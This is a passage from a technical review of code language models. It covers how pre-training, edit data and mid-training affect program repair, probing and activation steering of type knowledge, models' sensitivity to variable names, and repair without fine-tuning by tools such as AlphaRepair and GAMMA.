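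The pre-training task also explains less of the ranking than it seems to. CoTexT, DeepDebug and T5-learning have the same kind of network and the same task, and differ only in whether and how they were trained on comments. Their scores on short functions range from 16.58% to 20.15%, a range two thirds as wide as that of all 15 models. CodeT5 is distinguished by its identifier and comment tasks, but it scores just 0.21 points above CoTexT.

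Architecture also complicates the comparison. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with both an encoder and a decoder is twice the size of a model with only one of them, so they compare only models of the same size. An encoder can't write code by itself, so they gave the encoder-only models a decoder with random weights before fine-tuning. C-BERT therefore began learning repair with half of its network untrained, but it still reached three quarters of CodeT5's score on short functions and half on medium ones.

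That result suggests that fine-tuning accounts for much of the performance, but the study included no model trained from scratch on the repair pairs alone, so we can't tell how much. One comparison with earlier work instead suggests that pre-training matters. T5-learning scored 10% on short functions and 3% on medium ones when its original developers pre-trained it on Java alone. With all six languages in the pre-training data, it scored 16.58% and 7.30%. Niu and colleagues credit the extra data, which is plausible if the two set-ups didn't differ in other important ways.

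Tufano, Pascarella and Bavota (2023), in *Automating Code-Related Tasks Through Transformers*, included models without pre-training. They found that pre-training helps a great deal when its dataset is much larger than the fine-tuning set, but not when the two are of similar size. They tested this on code completion and summarisation, but pre-training should also help repair a great deal, since researchers can usually collect only tens of thousands of bug-fix pairs. They also designed a pre-training task for repair, in which the model fixes bugs injected into code. Across their tasks, plain masking was almost always the best choice or close to it, and a specialised pre-training task helped only if it closely resembled the final task and taught something that masking can't.

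All of these scores come after fine-tuning on thousands of real edits, so they measure how good a starting point each model was for learning repair, not how much it could repair without fine-tuning.

### Pre-training a model to edit

In *CoditT5* (2022), Zhang, Panthaplackel and colleagues examined how models like CodeT5 fail at editing, even after fine-tuning. CodeT5 returned 8.0% of short faulty functions and 10.1% of medium ones unchanged. In code review, where the input includes a reviewer's comment on what to change, it returned the code unchanged 29.3% of the time. At other times it changed too much. When one reviewer pointed out that a check used `numSegments` where it should have used `capacityFactor`, CodeT5 deleted the whole check.

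Zhang and colleagues continued CodeT5's pre-training with a new task. They damaged functions from CodeSearchNet at random, imitating the proportions of edits they had measured in real bug fixes and code reviews (49% deletions, 30% replacements and 21% insertions). They then trained the model to undo the damage in two steps. First it writes an edit plan, a list of operations such as replacing one piece of code with another, and then it writes the complete function. For the shipping function, the plan would be to replace `-` with `+`. The model needs the second step because a plan can be ambiguous. An instruction to insert a word, for example, may not specify where.

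The resulting model, CoditT5, copied the faulty function less than 1% of the time. Its exact-match score was 37.5% on short functions, compared with 34.8% for CodeT5, and 30.0% on medium ones, compared with 26.7%. These scores are much higher than those in Niu and colleagues' study because the input also contained the developer's guidance about the fix and some surrounding code.

However, most of that gain came from the edit-plan format, not from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues also tested a CodeT5 that learned to write edit plans only during fine-tuning, and it scored 36.4% on short functions and 29.3% on medium ones. The format alone therefore accounts for more than half of the gain on short functions and about four fifths on medium ones, where the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

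CoditT5's pre-training edits were unlike real bugs. The model practised deletion by removing placeholder tokens from the code, and replacement by filling placeholders in. Only the insertions had no placeholder, so in about four out of five edits a placeholder showed where the problem was. A real bug has no such marker and often looks like reasonable code. CoditT5 therefore learned how to write a small edit but had little practice in finding the line that needs one.

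The best results came from combining the two models. CoditT5 generated 20 candidates for each bug, and Zhang and colleagues ranked them by the sum of the two models' log-probabilities. This raised exact match to 40.2% and 32.1%. In one case, CoditT5 made the right edit but wrote `new ArrayList(filters)` without the element type, and adding CodeT5's score moved the complete version, `new ArrayList<TagVFilter>(filters)`, to the top. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the method is a rough version of the Bayes calculation, using CodeT5 to estimate how likely the code is and CoditT5 to estimate how likely the edit is.

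### Learning from real edits

Repairing randomly damaged code can't teach a model that one change often requires another. If a programmer adds a parameter to a function, for example, the code that calls the function has to change too. *Coeditor* (2023) describes a model that learns from such related changes, using commits from 1,550 Python projects. For each modified piece of code, the model sees the earlier changes in the same commit and predicts which lines to delete and add. Git doesn't record the order of changes within a commit, so *Coeditor* orders them by their position in the code and by which modules import which. In some training problems part of the edit is already in place, such as two of the six changed lines, and the model has to predict the rest. The model therefore learns how programmers edit code, though the commits are not necessarily bug fixes.

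Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5*, wanted repairs that beginners could recognise as their own program. They fine-tuned CodeT5 on 52,526 pairs from a website that tests solutions to programming exercises, each pairing a wrong submission with the same person's later correct one. For every new wrong program, the model wrote 100 candidates. The system discarded those that failed the site's hidden tests and suggested the passing program closest to the original. At least one candidate passed 92.0% of the time. The suggestion differed from the wrong program by 6.8 characters on average, compared with 11.3 for the learners' own corrections.

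That comparison somewhat favors the model, because its average omits the 8% of programs it couldn't repair. Some learners also needed several attempts, and their distance is measured from the first, so it includes all their later changes. But even when the closest candidate wasn't selected, the model's correct programs were only 8.3 characters from the original on average, so it had learned to stay close to its input. It probably learned this from the training pairs rather than from pre-training. The training and test programs came from the same 44 exercises, with over a thousand training pairs for each, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar code.

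### Training on millions of commits

Commits are the obvious source of large numbers of real edits. *CommitBART* (2022), an early attempt by Liu, Li and colleagues, pre-trained a model on 7.99 million of them. Lin and colleagues continued training CodeT5 on 1.5 million commits from 35,530 popular projects. Their input was a diff, which lists the lines a change removed and added, with a few unchanged lines around them. The commit message described the change, much as a comment describes a function.

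The resulting model, CCT5, had a 22% higher BLEU score than CodeT5 at writing commit messages. It also beat earlier models at updating comments, predicting which changes would introduce defects, and code review. These results show that training on edits teaches a model something that training on code snapshots does not, but the tasks all involve describing or judging someone else's change rather than repairing a program.

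Chopra measured the histories of 306 randomly chosen repositories and found that about 90% of the tokens in a changed file had existed before the change. A model that trains on complete before-and-after files therefore mostly learns to copy, and copying was already one of CodeT5's faults. To reduce copying, StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, was trained on commits that in 80% of cases showed only the change and up to 32 lines around it.

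Other projects used commits for fine-tuning. The OctoPack project collected CommitPack, which contains the file contents before and after 57.7 million commits. It then filtered this into CommitPackFT, mainly by keeping commits whose messages begin with an imperative verb, because a message like "Fix the date parser" reads like an instruction to a model. *Can It Edit?* (2023) describes fine-tuning on smaller sets of about 22,600 and 24,100 commits, where the loss was computed only on the code after the change, so the model could use the old version as input without learning to write it.

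By 2025, commits had become part of pre-training. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports collecting 74 million commits from 140,000 well-maintained repositories, about 100 billion tokens after cleaning. The model receives the commit message, the project's README and directory tree, and five relevant files, and predicts which files change and how. The premise that pre-training teaches how programmers change code is much more plausible for a model like this than for the original CodeT5 or Codex.

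### What pull requests add

Recent studies measure what such data contribute to repair by adding a stage called mid-training, which continues pre-training on narrower data before fine-tuning. Much of that data comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that its maintainers review and then accept or reject. A pull request may contain several commits and often links to a report of the problem it solves.

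Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started with 16.4 million pull requests and kept 2 million. They discarded those that bots wrote, that maintainers did not accept, or that changed no real source code, and they excluded every repository used in SWE-bench. They then rewrote each change as search/replace blocks, which quote the old code and give its replacement. A diff locates the change partly by line numbers, which a model can easily get wrong. To write a search block, the model has to reproduce the faulty lines, which infilling discards.

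Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters resolved 17.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning alone, and 30.6% when mid-training came first. Part of the gain came from better formatting, since the share of patches that could be applied rose from 81.8% to 95.2%. Among the patches that could be applied, the share that solved the problem also rose, from about 22% to 32%.

How the edits were presented also mattered. Mid-training on a similar amount of less carefully filtered pull requests, written as diffs, reached only 20.4%. It also lowered the model's HumanEval score from 54.1% to 47.6%, whereas the cleaned data raised it to 59.8%. With Python data only, search/replace blocks with linked problem reports gave 27.8%. Replacing the blocks with diffs reduced this to 24.4%, and leaving out the problem reports reduced it to 25.7%.

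Two other studies of 2026 report smaller gains from such data. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), mid-training used 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests. The fine-tuning data consisted of agent traces, which are records of an AI agent's commands and their results as it works on a task. The smaller fine-tuning set had 0.11 billion tokens and the larger 0.7 billion. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, used 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning data on a model from the chip company NVIDIA. Their mid-training data included pull requests, commit histories, whole repositories and build logs. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

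| Study | Model and fine-tuning | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Dev* | 32 billion parameters, smaller set | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| *daVinci-Dev* | 32 billion parameters, larger set | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| *daVinci-Dev* | 72 billion parameters, smaller set | 38.0% | 46.4% |
| *daVinci-Dev* | 72 billion parameters, larger set | 56.6% | 58.2% |
| Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 100 billion tokens | 59.7% | 60.5% |

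In *daVinci-Dev*, the larger fine-tuning set cut the gain from 4.7 points to 1.1 on the smaller model and from 8.4 to 1.6 on the larger one. Tufano and colleagues similarly found, with much smaller models, that pre-training mattered most when fine-tuning data were scarce. The 13-point gain that Zhu and colleagues saw may also be partly due to their small fine-tuning set, which had about 75,000 examples, and their weak baseline.

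Singhal and colleagues did not see the gain shrink in this way. When they added a small share of agent traces to the mid-training data, the model gained 0.8 points after 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning and 3.8 points after 100 billion, which took it to 63.5%. *daVinci-Dev* notes that a merged pull request records which files changed but not how the developer found them or how failed tests shaped the fix, which is probably why the traces helped. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison only once and warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, so the 0.8-point gain without traces may not be real.

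Singhal and colleagues tested how well a model follows edits using LoCoDiff, in which the model must reproduce the current version of a file from its history of changes. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training without diff data, the model reproduced 1.3% of the files exactly. When half of the tokens were diff data, it reproduced 29.8%. Training on diffs can therefore make a model much better at following edits while barely changing its success at fixing bugs.

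Improvements in repair don't require edit data either. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) used only snapshots of code, from which it removed whole functions for the model to restore, choosing ones that were complex but could be inferred from the surrounding code. With just 2.6 billion tokens of this data, three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters gained between 2.8 and 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the benefit of training on pull requests may therefore come from extra training on code from real repositories, whether or not it shows a change. Separating the two effects would require training the same model on equal amounts of edits and of plain code, then comparing how many bugs each version fixes.

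## What code models represent about types

A model learns more about types than about edits from snapshots of code. Java programmers declare the type of almost every variable, and many Python programmers add optional annotations, such as `s: str` for an argument that holds text. A single version of a file can thus contain a variable, its type and the operations on it. But a model could also predict types fairly well from names alone, without learning what the operations imply about types.

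A model that has learned type rules may still not apply them when it writes code. Researchers read a model's internal activations to test whether it stores type knowledge, and alter those activations to test whether it uses that knowledge.

### Probes, control tasks and selectivity

Each layer of a Transformer outputs an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the code from an activation. To build one for types, researchers run the model on thousands of programs, record the activation at a chosen point in each, and train the probe to predict the correct types from those activations, without changing the model's weights. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes one weighted sum of the numbers for each possible type and picks the type with the highest sum.

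An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model represents types, because the probe is itself trained. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible probe with enough data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. It might learn that `count` goes with `int` and `name` with `str`, and so score well on activations that encode only the variable's name.

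They measure this risk with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The random labels mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a text model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech as the labels. A small neural network probe, with one hidden layer, labelled 97.3% of words correctly but also got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. A linear probe was almost as accurate, at 97.2%, but got only 71.2% of the random labels right, for a selectivity of 26.0. The network's result is weak evidence about ELMo because memorising words could explain most of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models,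 interprets low selectivity in the same way.

### Early probes of code models

*What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021) applied probing to code models, using four tasks. The models encoded some syntax and meaning, but they beat the baseline by less than expected.

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) tested CodeT5 and other models on eight tasks. For one task, Troshin and Chirkova inserted a print statement into a Java function and trained a linear probe to predict whether the printed variable existed at that point. The probe on CodeT5 was wrong 1.4% of the time on this task, 4.6% when detecting a variable name swapped for another from the same function, and 16.1% when predicting whether one variable's value came from another. CodeT5 and GraphCodeBERT did best on the variable tasks, probably because their pre-training had included related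 tasks.

The probes did worse on the task closest to program repair, which was to tell apart 550 accepted and 384 rejected solutions to one programming-contest problem. CodeT5's probe was wrong 22.8% of the time, and all the models scored close to a baseline that only counted which tokens appeared. Troshin and Chirkova concluded that the models had learned basic properties of code but lacked a deeper understanding of its meaning.

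They compared their probes with simple baselines and ran no control tasks, but they also compared pre-trained versions of PLBART with versions trained from scratch on the final task. Probes usually did much worse on the versions trained from scratch, so much of the information must have come from pre-training. None of the eight tasks was to predict a variable's type.

### Types in Java and Python

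Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, probed for types directly. They generated small programs, each with two functions and a call in which the function's last letter is missing. A program in their style looks like this:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x * 2.5

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = [4, 7]
y = f_____(n)
```

The missing letter must be `b`, because Python can't multiply a list by 2.5. To predict it, the model has to recognise that `n` is a list and work out from the function bodies which function accepts one.

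Gorgone and Carcassi wrote 90,000 such programs in each of three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. The three sets share the same programs but have different random names and values. The eight types were text, true/false values, whole numbers, floats, and lists of each. They ran the programs through two open code models, SantaCoder with 1.1 billion parameters and Code Llama with 7 billion, and recorded the activation at the point where the model would fill the blank. Linear probes then predicted the argument's type, the type of the result, and which function belonged in the call.

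Unlike Hewitt and Liang's, their control task drew a new random label for every example. These labels are unrelated to the activations, so the control score stays near chance and selectivity is effectively accuracy minus a constant. The maximum selectivity is 87.5 for the eight types and 50 for the choice between two functions. This control can't detect whether the probe has memorised words. Random names reduce that risk, but a probe's success on a language it never trained on is stronger evidence against memorisation.

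These are the selectivities of probes trained on Python without annotations:

| Model | Predicted property | Tested on unannotated Python | Tested on Java | Tested on unannotated Python with misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | Argument type | 85 | 73 | 76 |
| SantaCoder | Result type | 40 | 53 | 32 |
| SantaCoder | Function | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Code Llama | Argument type | 84 | 47 | 61 |
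| Code Llama | Result type | 44 | 45 | 32 |
| Code Llama | Function | 12 | 29 | 4 |

SantaCoder's probe identified about 86% of the argument types in Java (a selectivity of 73), and Code Llama's identified about 60% (a selectivity of 47). Guessing would give 12.5%. Neither probe was trained on Java programs or written annotations, and the syntax differs between the two languages. For example, the Python list `["a", "b"]` becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. Both models therefore seem to represent types in a form that the two languages partly share.

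Linear probes for the function choice scored near chance in unannotated Python, at about 54% for SantaCoder and 62% for Code Llama. Probes trained and tested on Java scored 97% and 100%. In Java, the accepted type appears beside each function's name, whereas in unannotated Python the model has to infer it from the body. The Python activations thus held the argument's type but gave little sign that the models had matched it to the right function. This result doesn't prove that the models couldn't make the match, because a linear probe at a single position can miss information stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form. Code Llama's scores rose after Gorgone and Carcassi corrected a mistake in their set-up that had split the model's blank marker into four tokens.

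The last column of the table gives results for programs in which every variable and function has a name that contradicts its type, such as `var_str` for a whole number. Selectivity for argument types fell by 9 points for SantaCoder and by 23 for Code Llama. On Java programs with misleading names, the same probes' scores fell from 73 to 53 for SantaCoder and from 47 to 28 for Code Llama. In the worst case, a Code Llama probe trained on Java and tested on annotated Python fell from 77 to 36, even though the annotations still gave the right types. The activations kept much of the type information, but the names clearly affected them too.

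The experiment covers only eight simple types, while real programs also use many programmer-defined classes. The programs it used were also short and artificial. Gorgone and Carcassi did not probe an untrained network for comparison, so they can't tell how much of the signal came from pre-training and how much a probe could extract from the visible text, in which `[4, 7]` is plainly a list of numbers.

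### Information that a model holds but may not use

Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that their probes can't show whether the models use type information when they generate code. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between encoding information and using it can be. The paper studies the roles variables play, such as keeping a running total or holding the best candidate found so far, in five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

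Probes recovered these roles well, and giving a variable a neutral name lowered their scores by at most 1.7 points on a ranking scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Vasson and colleagues then tried to change the programs that three of the models wrote by altering their activations along directions associated with each role. Removing a direction from the smallest model made the role disappear from 41 of 91 programs, but only 2 of those 41 passed the tests. Across the three models, changes that left a working program were 0.9 to 3.7 points more common than with random directions, and these differences could easily be due to chance. A probe can find a direction that tracks a property even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce its output.

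### Steering a model towards the right type

The best evidence that code models use what they represent about types comes from *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025; first released in 2024). The models had to fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with types. For example, the blank in `def is_palindrome(s: ____)` should be `str`. Both languages let programmers leave annotations out, and no algorithm can always find the best missing one.

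The 2024 experiments used two sizes of StarCoderBase, an open model related to StarCoder. Lucchetti and Guha started with real programs for which the model predicted a type correctly. They then randomly renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other annotations, which leaves a program's behaviour and types unchanged, until the model got the type wrong. In one Python program, the argument `config` held a dictionary, and the model correctly predicted `dict`. After they renamed the argument `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a made-up type.

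This gave them pairs of programs, an original p⁺ that the model got right and an edited version p⁻ that it got wrong. They recorded the activation A at the last token before the missing type in both programs and averaged the differences over the set D of pairs:

v = (1/|D|) Σ (A(p⁺) − A(p⁻)).

Suppose that activations had just two numbers and there were two pairs. In one pair, the original program gives (3, 1) and the edited program (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). In the other, the programs give (5, 4) and (1, 3), so the difference is (4, 1). The average is

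v = ½ [(2, −1) + (4, 1)] = (3, 0).

The edits lowered the first number in both pairs, so it is positive in v. They raised the second number in one pair and lowered it in the other, so those changes cancel. If the model fails on a new edited program with activation (0, 2), adding v changes the activation to (3, 2), and the later layers continue from there. If a high first number is associated with correct predictions, this makes the model more likely to give the right type. The real vectors came from hundreds of pairs with many different answers, so they can't simply push the model towards one type such as `dict`. Adding such a vector to a model's activations is called activation steering.

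Lucchetti and Guha added the vectors at five neighbouring layers in the middle of the network and tested programs that had played no part in computing them. The model had failed on every test program, so its accuracy without steering was zero. As a baseline they added a random vector, since any disturbance might sometimes knock the model into a right answer. The 2024 results for the model with 1 billion parameters were:

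| Edits that caused the mistake | Python, steered | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
| Deleted annotations | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Renamed variables | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| All kinds of edit | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

Vectors from one language also worked in the other. On programs with renamed types, TypeScript vectors corrected 85% of the Python mistakes, compared with 90% for Python's own vectors, and Python vectors corrected 77% of the TypeScript mistakes. Transfer was weaker when all kinds of edit were included. TypeScript vectors corrected 27% of the Python mistakes, compared with 36% for Python's own, and Python vectors corrected 34% of the TypeScript mistakes, compared with 51% for TypeScript's own.

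They also fine-tuned the smaller model on Python programs with renamed types, and after one pass through the data it matched the steered model's accuracy. Fine-tuning on a narrow task shows roughly how well a model can do it, so they took this as a sign that steering acts on the part of the model that predicts types. But they made the comparison only on the edit where steering did best, and they left it out of the published version.

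The published version extends the steering to five models, including Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, steering in the middle layers corrected 50 to 60% of the mistakes. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always did worse than steering. But steering needs access to the activations, which companies that sell a model through an API rarely give, and this limits how well such models can serve as knowledge bases that developers query.

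### How good is the evidence for a type mechanism?

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have learned a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that misleading code fails to activate it. The comparison with random vectors shows that the direction of the change matters, and the transfer between languages shows that the vectors don't depend on one language's syntax.

The results for renamed variables are much weaker. The steering vector corrected 24% of those mistakes in Python and 29% in TypeScript, only 7 and 3 points more than a random vector. The benefit over the random vector was clearer in the larger StarCoderBase, at 20% against 11% in Python and 26% against 9% in TypeScript, but most of the mistakes remained. Renamed variables are the most direct test of the claim, because a mechanism that works out types from what the code does should hardly depend on variable names.

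One possible explanation is that some of the "mistakes" were acceptable answers. A program may pass the type checker, a tool that looks for type errors without running the code, with the vague type `dict` where its author wrote the more specific `Config`. Across all models and edits, Lucchetti and Guha found that steering worked less well where more of the wrong answers passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69). They infer that steering helps a model avoid type errors but does not make its answers more precise. If renaming a variable often makes the model fall back on a vaguer type, the low figures partly reflect strict scoring. The models would still lack the precision developers need, since an annotation of `any`, which allows every type, is nearly always legal but tells developers almost nothing.

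The vector may also partly encode how ordinary the code looks, which would be a simpler effect. It is an average difference, and every edited program contains something unusual, such as a placeholder name or a missing annotation. Adding it might then make the model treat the program as ordinary code, which would help in both languages because the edits were the same in both. Lucchetti and Guha also note that most of the models had trained on the original files, so an edit may stop a model from recognising a file it otherwise would. Testing a random vector doesn't rule out either explanation. A better control would be a vector computed from edits that make the code look just as odd but leave the prediction correct.

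Their conclusion seems right for renamed types. After a type is renamed, the models can still reach the right answer, and a small intervention restores it in most cases. For renamed variables, the evidence suggests that much of the models' apparent knowledge of the type depended on the variable's name.

### How much names matter

Lucchetti and Guha searched for edits that broke a prediction and tested only the failures, so their figures don't show how often an ordinary renaming causes a mistake. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, measured this on 317 variables from 217 Python projects. They removed annotations and comments that revealed the type, and kept only variables whose type can be inferred from nearby code. Each model chose from 15 types for each variable when it had its original name, a meaningless placeholder,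 and a name taken from a variable of a different type.

| Variable's name | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Renaming the variable never changed performance by a statistically significant amount, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better with misleading names. A model that relied mostly on the variable's name would have done far worse, so these models could evidently work out the type from the surrounding code. The test was fairly easy, however, because all the other names stayed the same and the evidence for the type was always nearby.

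*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) used a harder test, based on a formal system for describing types. It compares a model's accuracy on ordinary problems with its accuracy after names are rewritten without changing the problems' meaning. The two best models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept 64% and 62% of their original accuracy. The problems and models differ from those of Shen and colleagues, but together the results suggest that a model performs well despite one bad name when other clues remain, and much less well when most of the helpful names are gone.

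Predicted types must also be consistent across a project. *TypyBench* (2025) tested models on whole Python repositories without types. The best models usually predicted types similar to the real ones, but they struggled with complex nested types and made many consistency errors across a repository. For example, a function might return one type where the code that calls it expects another.

Names have a larger effect on other tasks. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which of two descriptions matched a function. It chose correctly 92.8% of the time with the original names and 52.4%, close to chance, with names borrowed from the function that the other description belonged to. They also fine-tuned CodeT5 to summarise functions. Its score for overlap with a human summary fell from 22.6 to 16.8 with placeholder names and to 11.7 with misleading names. The fall with placeholders is partly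 reasonable, because names often indicate what a function is for. The further fall with misleading names is more worrying because the code still does the same thing.

Placeholder names did little harm to code completion, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved slightly more problems with them than with the original names. Misleading names lowered the four tested models' success rates by 17 to 34%. Repair tools may therefore do reasonably well on code with uninformative names but make mistakes when a name suggests the wrong purpose, as it may in buggy code.

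Renaming variables can still lower a newer model's accuracy. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports tests on CruxEval, a benchmark of reasoning about what short programs do when run. Renaming variables reduced the models' accuracy only slightly on average, but GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2% to about 76%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored about as well on the original programs, was more stable. GPT-5.2's drop could reflect a reliance on names or partial recognition of the original programs, which had been public since 2024. These results don't show how OpenAI's much stronger later models would do.

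Training can reduce this sensitivity. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two related models on code rewritten without changing its behaviour, for example by randomising variable names. The training rewarded a model for giving different versions of the same function similar internal representations. On rewritten test programs, this improved duplicate-code detection by a median of 8.1 points and program classification by 3.6, but recovered less than half of the performance lost to the rewriting. He and colleagues used the same kinds of rewriting in training and testing, so they do not claim general robustness.

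Researchers have tested sensitivity to names far less in program repair than in such classification tasks. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that test whether a model's answers stay the same when a program is rewritten without changing its behaviour. It recommends extending these tests to code repair, among other tasks.

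## Repairing programs without fine-tuning

A pre-trained model may encode a library's function names and a variable's type and still fail to use them to write a correct patch. From 2022, several groups tested whether models could do this by giving them bugs to fix without fine-tuning them on bug fixes. The results depended both on what the models had learned and on what the experimenters supplied, such as the fault's location, fix templates, worked examples and thousands of attempts.

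### How AlphaRepair works

Xia and Zhang (2022), in *Less Training, More Repairing Please*, built a repair tool called AlphaRepair on CodeBERT, the infilling model that Huang and colleagues used for Java type names. Their idea was that a tool doesn't need to learn what an edit looks like if a model can predict the correct code from the code around it. Here is a small bug to follow through the procedure:

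```python
def letter_at(word, position):
    if position < 0:
        return ""
    return word[position]
```

The function should return an empty string for any position outside the word, but it checks only for negative positions. The project has two tests. The first expects `letter_at("", 0)` to return an empty string, but it crashes. The second expects `letter_at("cat", 1)` to return `a`.

AlphaRepair starts from the location of the faulty line, here the `if`, and blanks out all or part of it in several ways. It can blank the whole line, or add a blank line before or after it. It can also keep some tokens at the start or end of the line and blank the rest. For conditions and method calls it has templates that blank a single part, such as an operator or an argument, or that add a condition. One template gives this:

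```python
    if position < 0 or ____:
```

CodeBERT predicts one token per blank, and the number of tokens in the fix isn't known in advance, so AlphaRepair tries every number of blanks from one up to the length of the faulty line plus ten, which is 15 here. It also puts the faulty line back into the input as a comment, so that details like the 3.00 in the shipping function are still available to the model.

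CodeBERT was pre-trained to fill scattered blanks, most of which had real code on both sides. In a repair, the blanks sit next to each other. AlphaRepair fills them from left to right and keeps the 25 most probable partial answers at each step. The scores from this pass are unreliable because CodeBERT chose each token while the later ones were still blank. AlphaRepair therefore scores every finished patch again, hiding one generated token at a time and taking its probability given all the others. Rescoring moved the correct patch up from 612th place to 418th on average. AlphaRepair generates up to 5,000 patches per bug, discards those that don't compile and runs the tests on the rest.

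### Ranking by sum and by mean entropy

AlphaRepair's score is the average logarithm of the token probabilities. With the sign reversed, this is the patch's mean entropy. Xia and colleagues compared it with sum entropy, which skips the averaging. For a patch of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

sum entropy = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

mean entropy = sum entropy / n.

A lower value means that the model finds the patch more natural, so tools test patches with low entropy first. Suppose the model gives these probabilities to three ways of filling the blank after `or`, counting each name and symbol as one token:

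| Filling | Token probabilities | Sum entropy | Mean entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `not word` | 0.3, 0.8 | 1.43 | 0.71 | Plausible but wrong |
| `position >= len(word)` | 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 0.9, 1 | 1.94 | 0.32 | Correct |
| `position > len(word)` | 0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 1, 0.9, 1 | 2.45 | 0.41 | Fails the empty-word test |

The filling `not word` passes both tests, but `letter_at("cat", 5)` still crashes. Sum entropy ranks this short patch first because every extra token can only add to a patch's total, so a tool that stops at the first plausible patch would return the wrong fix. Mean entropy ranks the correct patch first, but it can wrongly favour a long patch full of predictable code.

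On Defects4J 1.2, Xia and colleagues found that both rankings reached correct patches sooner than a random order, with sum entropy slightly better. They suggest that its preference for short patches helps, as older repair tools also favour simple changes. Entropy separated correct patches from those that failed the tests most clearly when Codex completed a single line from the code before it, with mean entropies of 0.19 and 0.57 respectively. When the models filled a gap using the code on both sides, the difference was much smaller, at 0.43 against 0.50 for Codex and 0.50 against 0.54 for CodeT5.

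### What AlphaRepair fixed, and what the model added

With each bug's true location supplied, AlphaRepair correctly fixed 74 of the 391 bugs in Defects4J 1.2. TBar, which uses hand-written templates, fixed 68, and Recoder, which learned from pairs of buggy and fixed code, fixed 65. Xia and Zhang then ran all three on 82 one-line bugs added in Defects4J 2.0. AlphaRepair fixed 36, Recoder 11 and TBar 8.

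One of the 36 draws on programming knowledge. The faulty condition compared a name with a list of HTML tags that lacked `script`. AlphaRepair added `script`, and its other candidates included `head`, `html` and `font`. No general template contains `script`, so it must have come from what CodeBERT learned about HTML or from clues in the surrounding code.

But CodeBERT's knowledge accounts for only part of the total. AlphaRepair fixed 20 bugs when it could only blank out the whole line. Keeping the start or end of the line added 28, the templates added 21, and showing the faulty line as a comment added 5. Nearly three quarters of the fixes thus depended on reusing the faulty line, although the shares might have been different if Xia and Zhang had added the parts in another order.

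*GAMMA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating what a model adds. TBar fills its templates with code from the file that contains the bug. GAMMA uses a revised set of TBar's templates but has a pre-trained model fill the blanks without fine-tuning. The model is usually UniXcoder, whose pre-training included restoring hidden tokens. The fix for one bug in Google's Closure Compiler replaces the method `indexOf` with `lastIndexOf`. TBar had the right template but couldn't find `lastIndexOf` in the file, while UniXcoder supplied it.

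GAMMA fixed 82 of the Defects4J 1.2 bugs, 14 more than TBar. It fixed 22 that TBar missed, but missed 8 that TBar fixed. On this benchmark, using the model's knowledge led to about a fifth more fixes than a local search. The gain is probably larger on bugs that the template writers had not studied, because TBar did badly on the newer Defects4J bugs. GAMMA fixed 45 of those and TBar fixed 8, but the two figures aren't comparable because GAMMA was tested on a wider set of 257.

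GAMMA fixed 80 bugs with CodeBERT in place of UniXcoder, but only 67 with an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT was a far larger model, but CodeBERT and UniXcoder had been trained to fill in this kind of blank. The way a tool queries a model can therefore matter more than how much knowledge the model contains.

### CodeT5 and Codex on the same bugs

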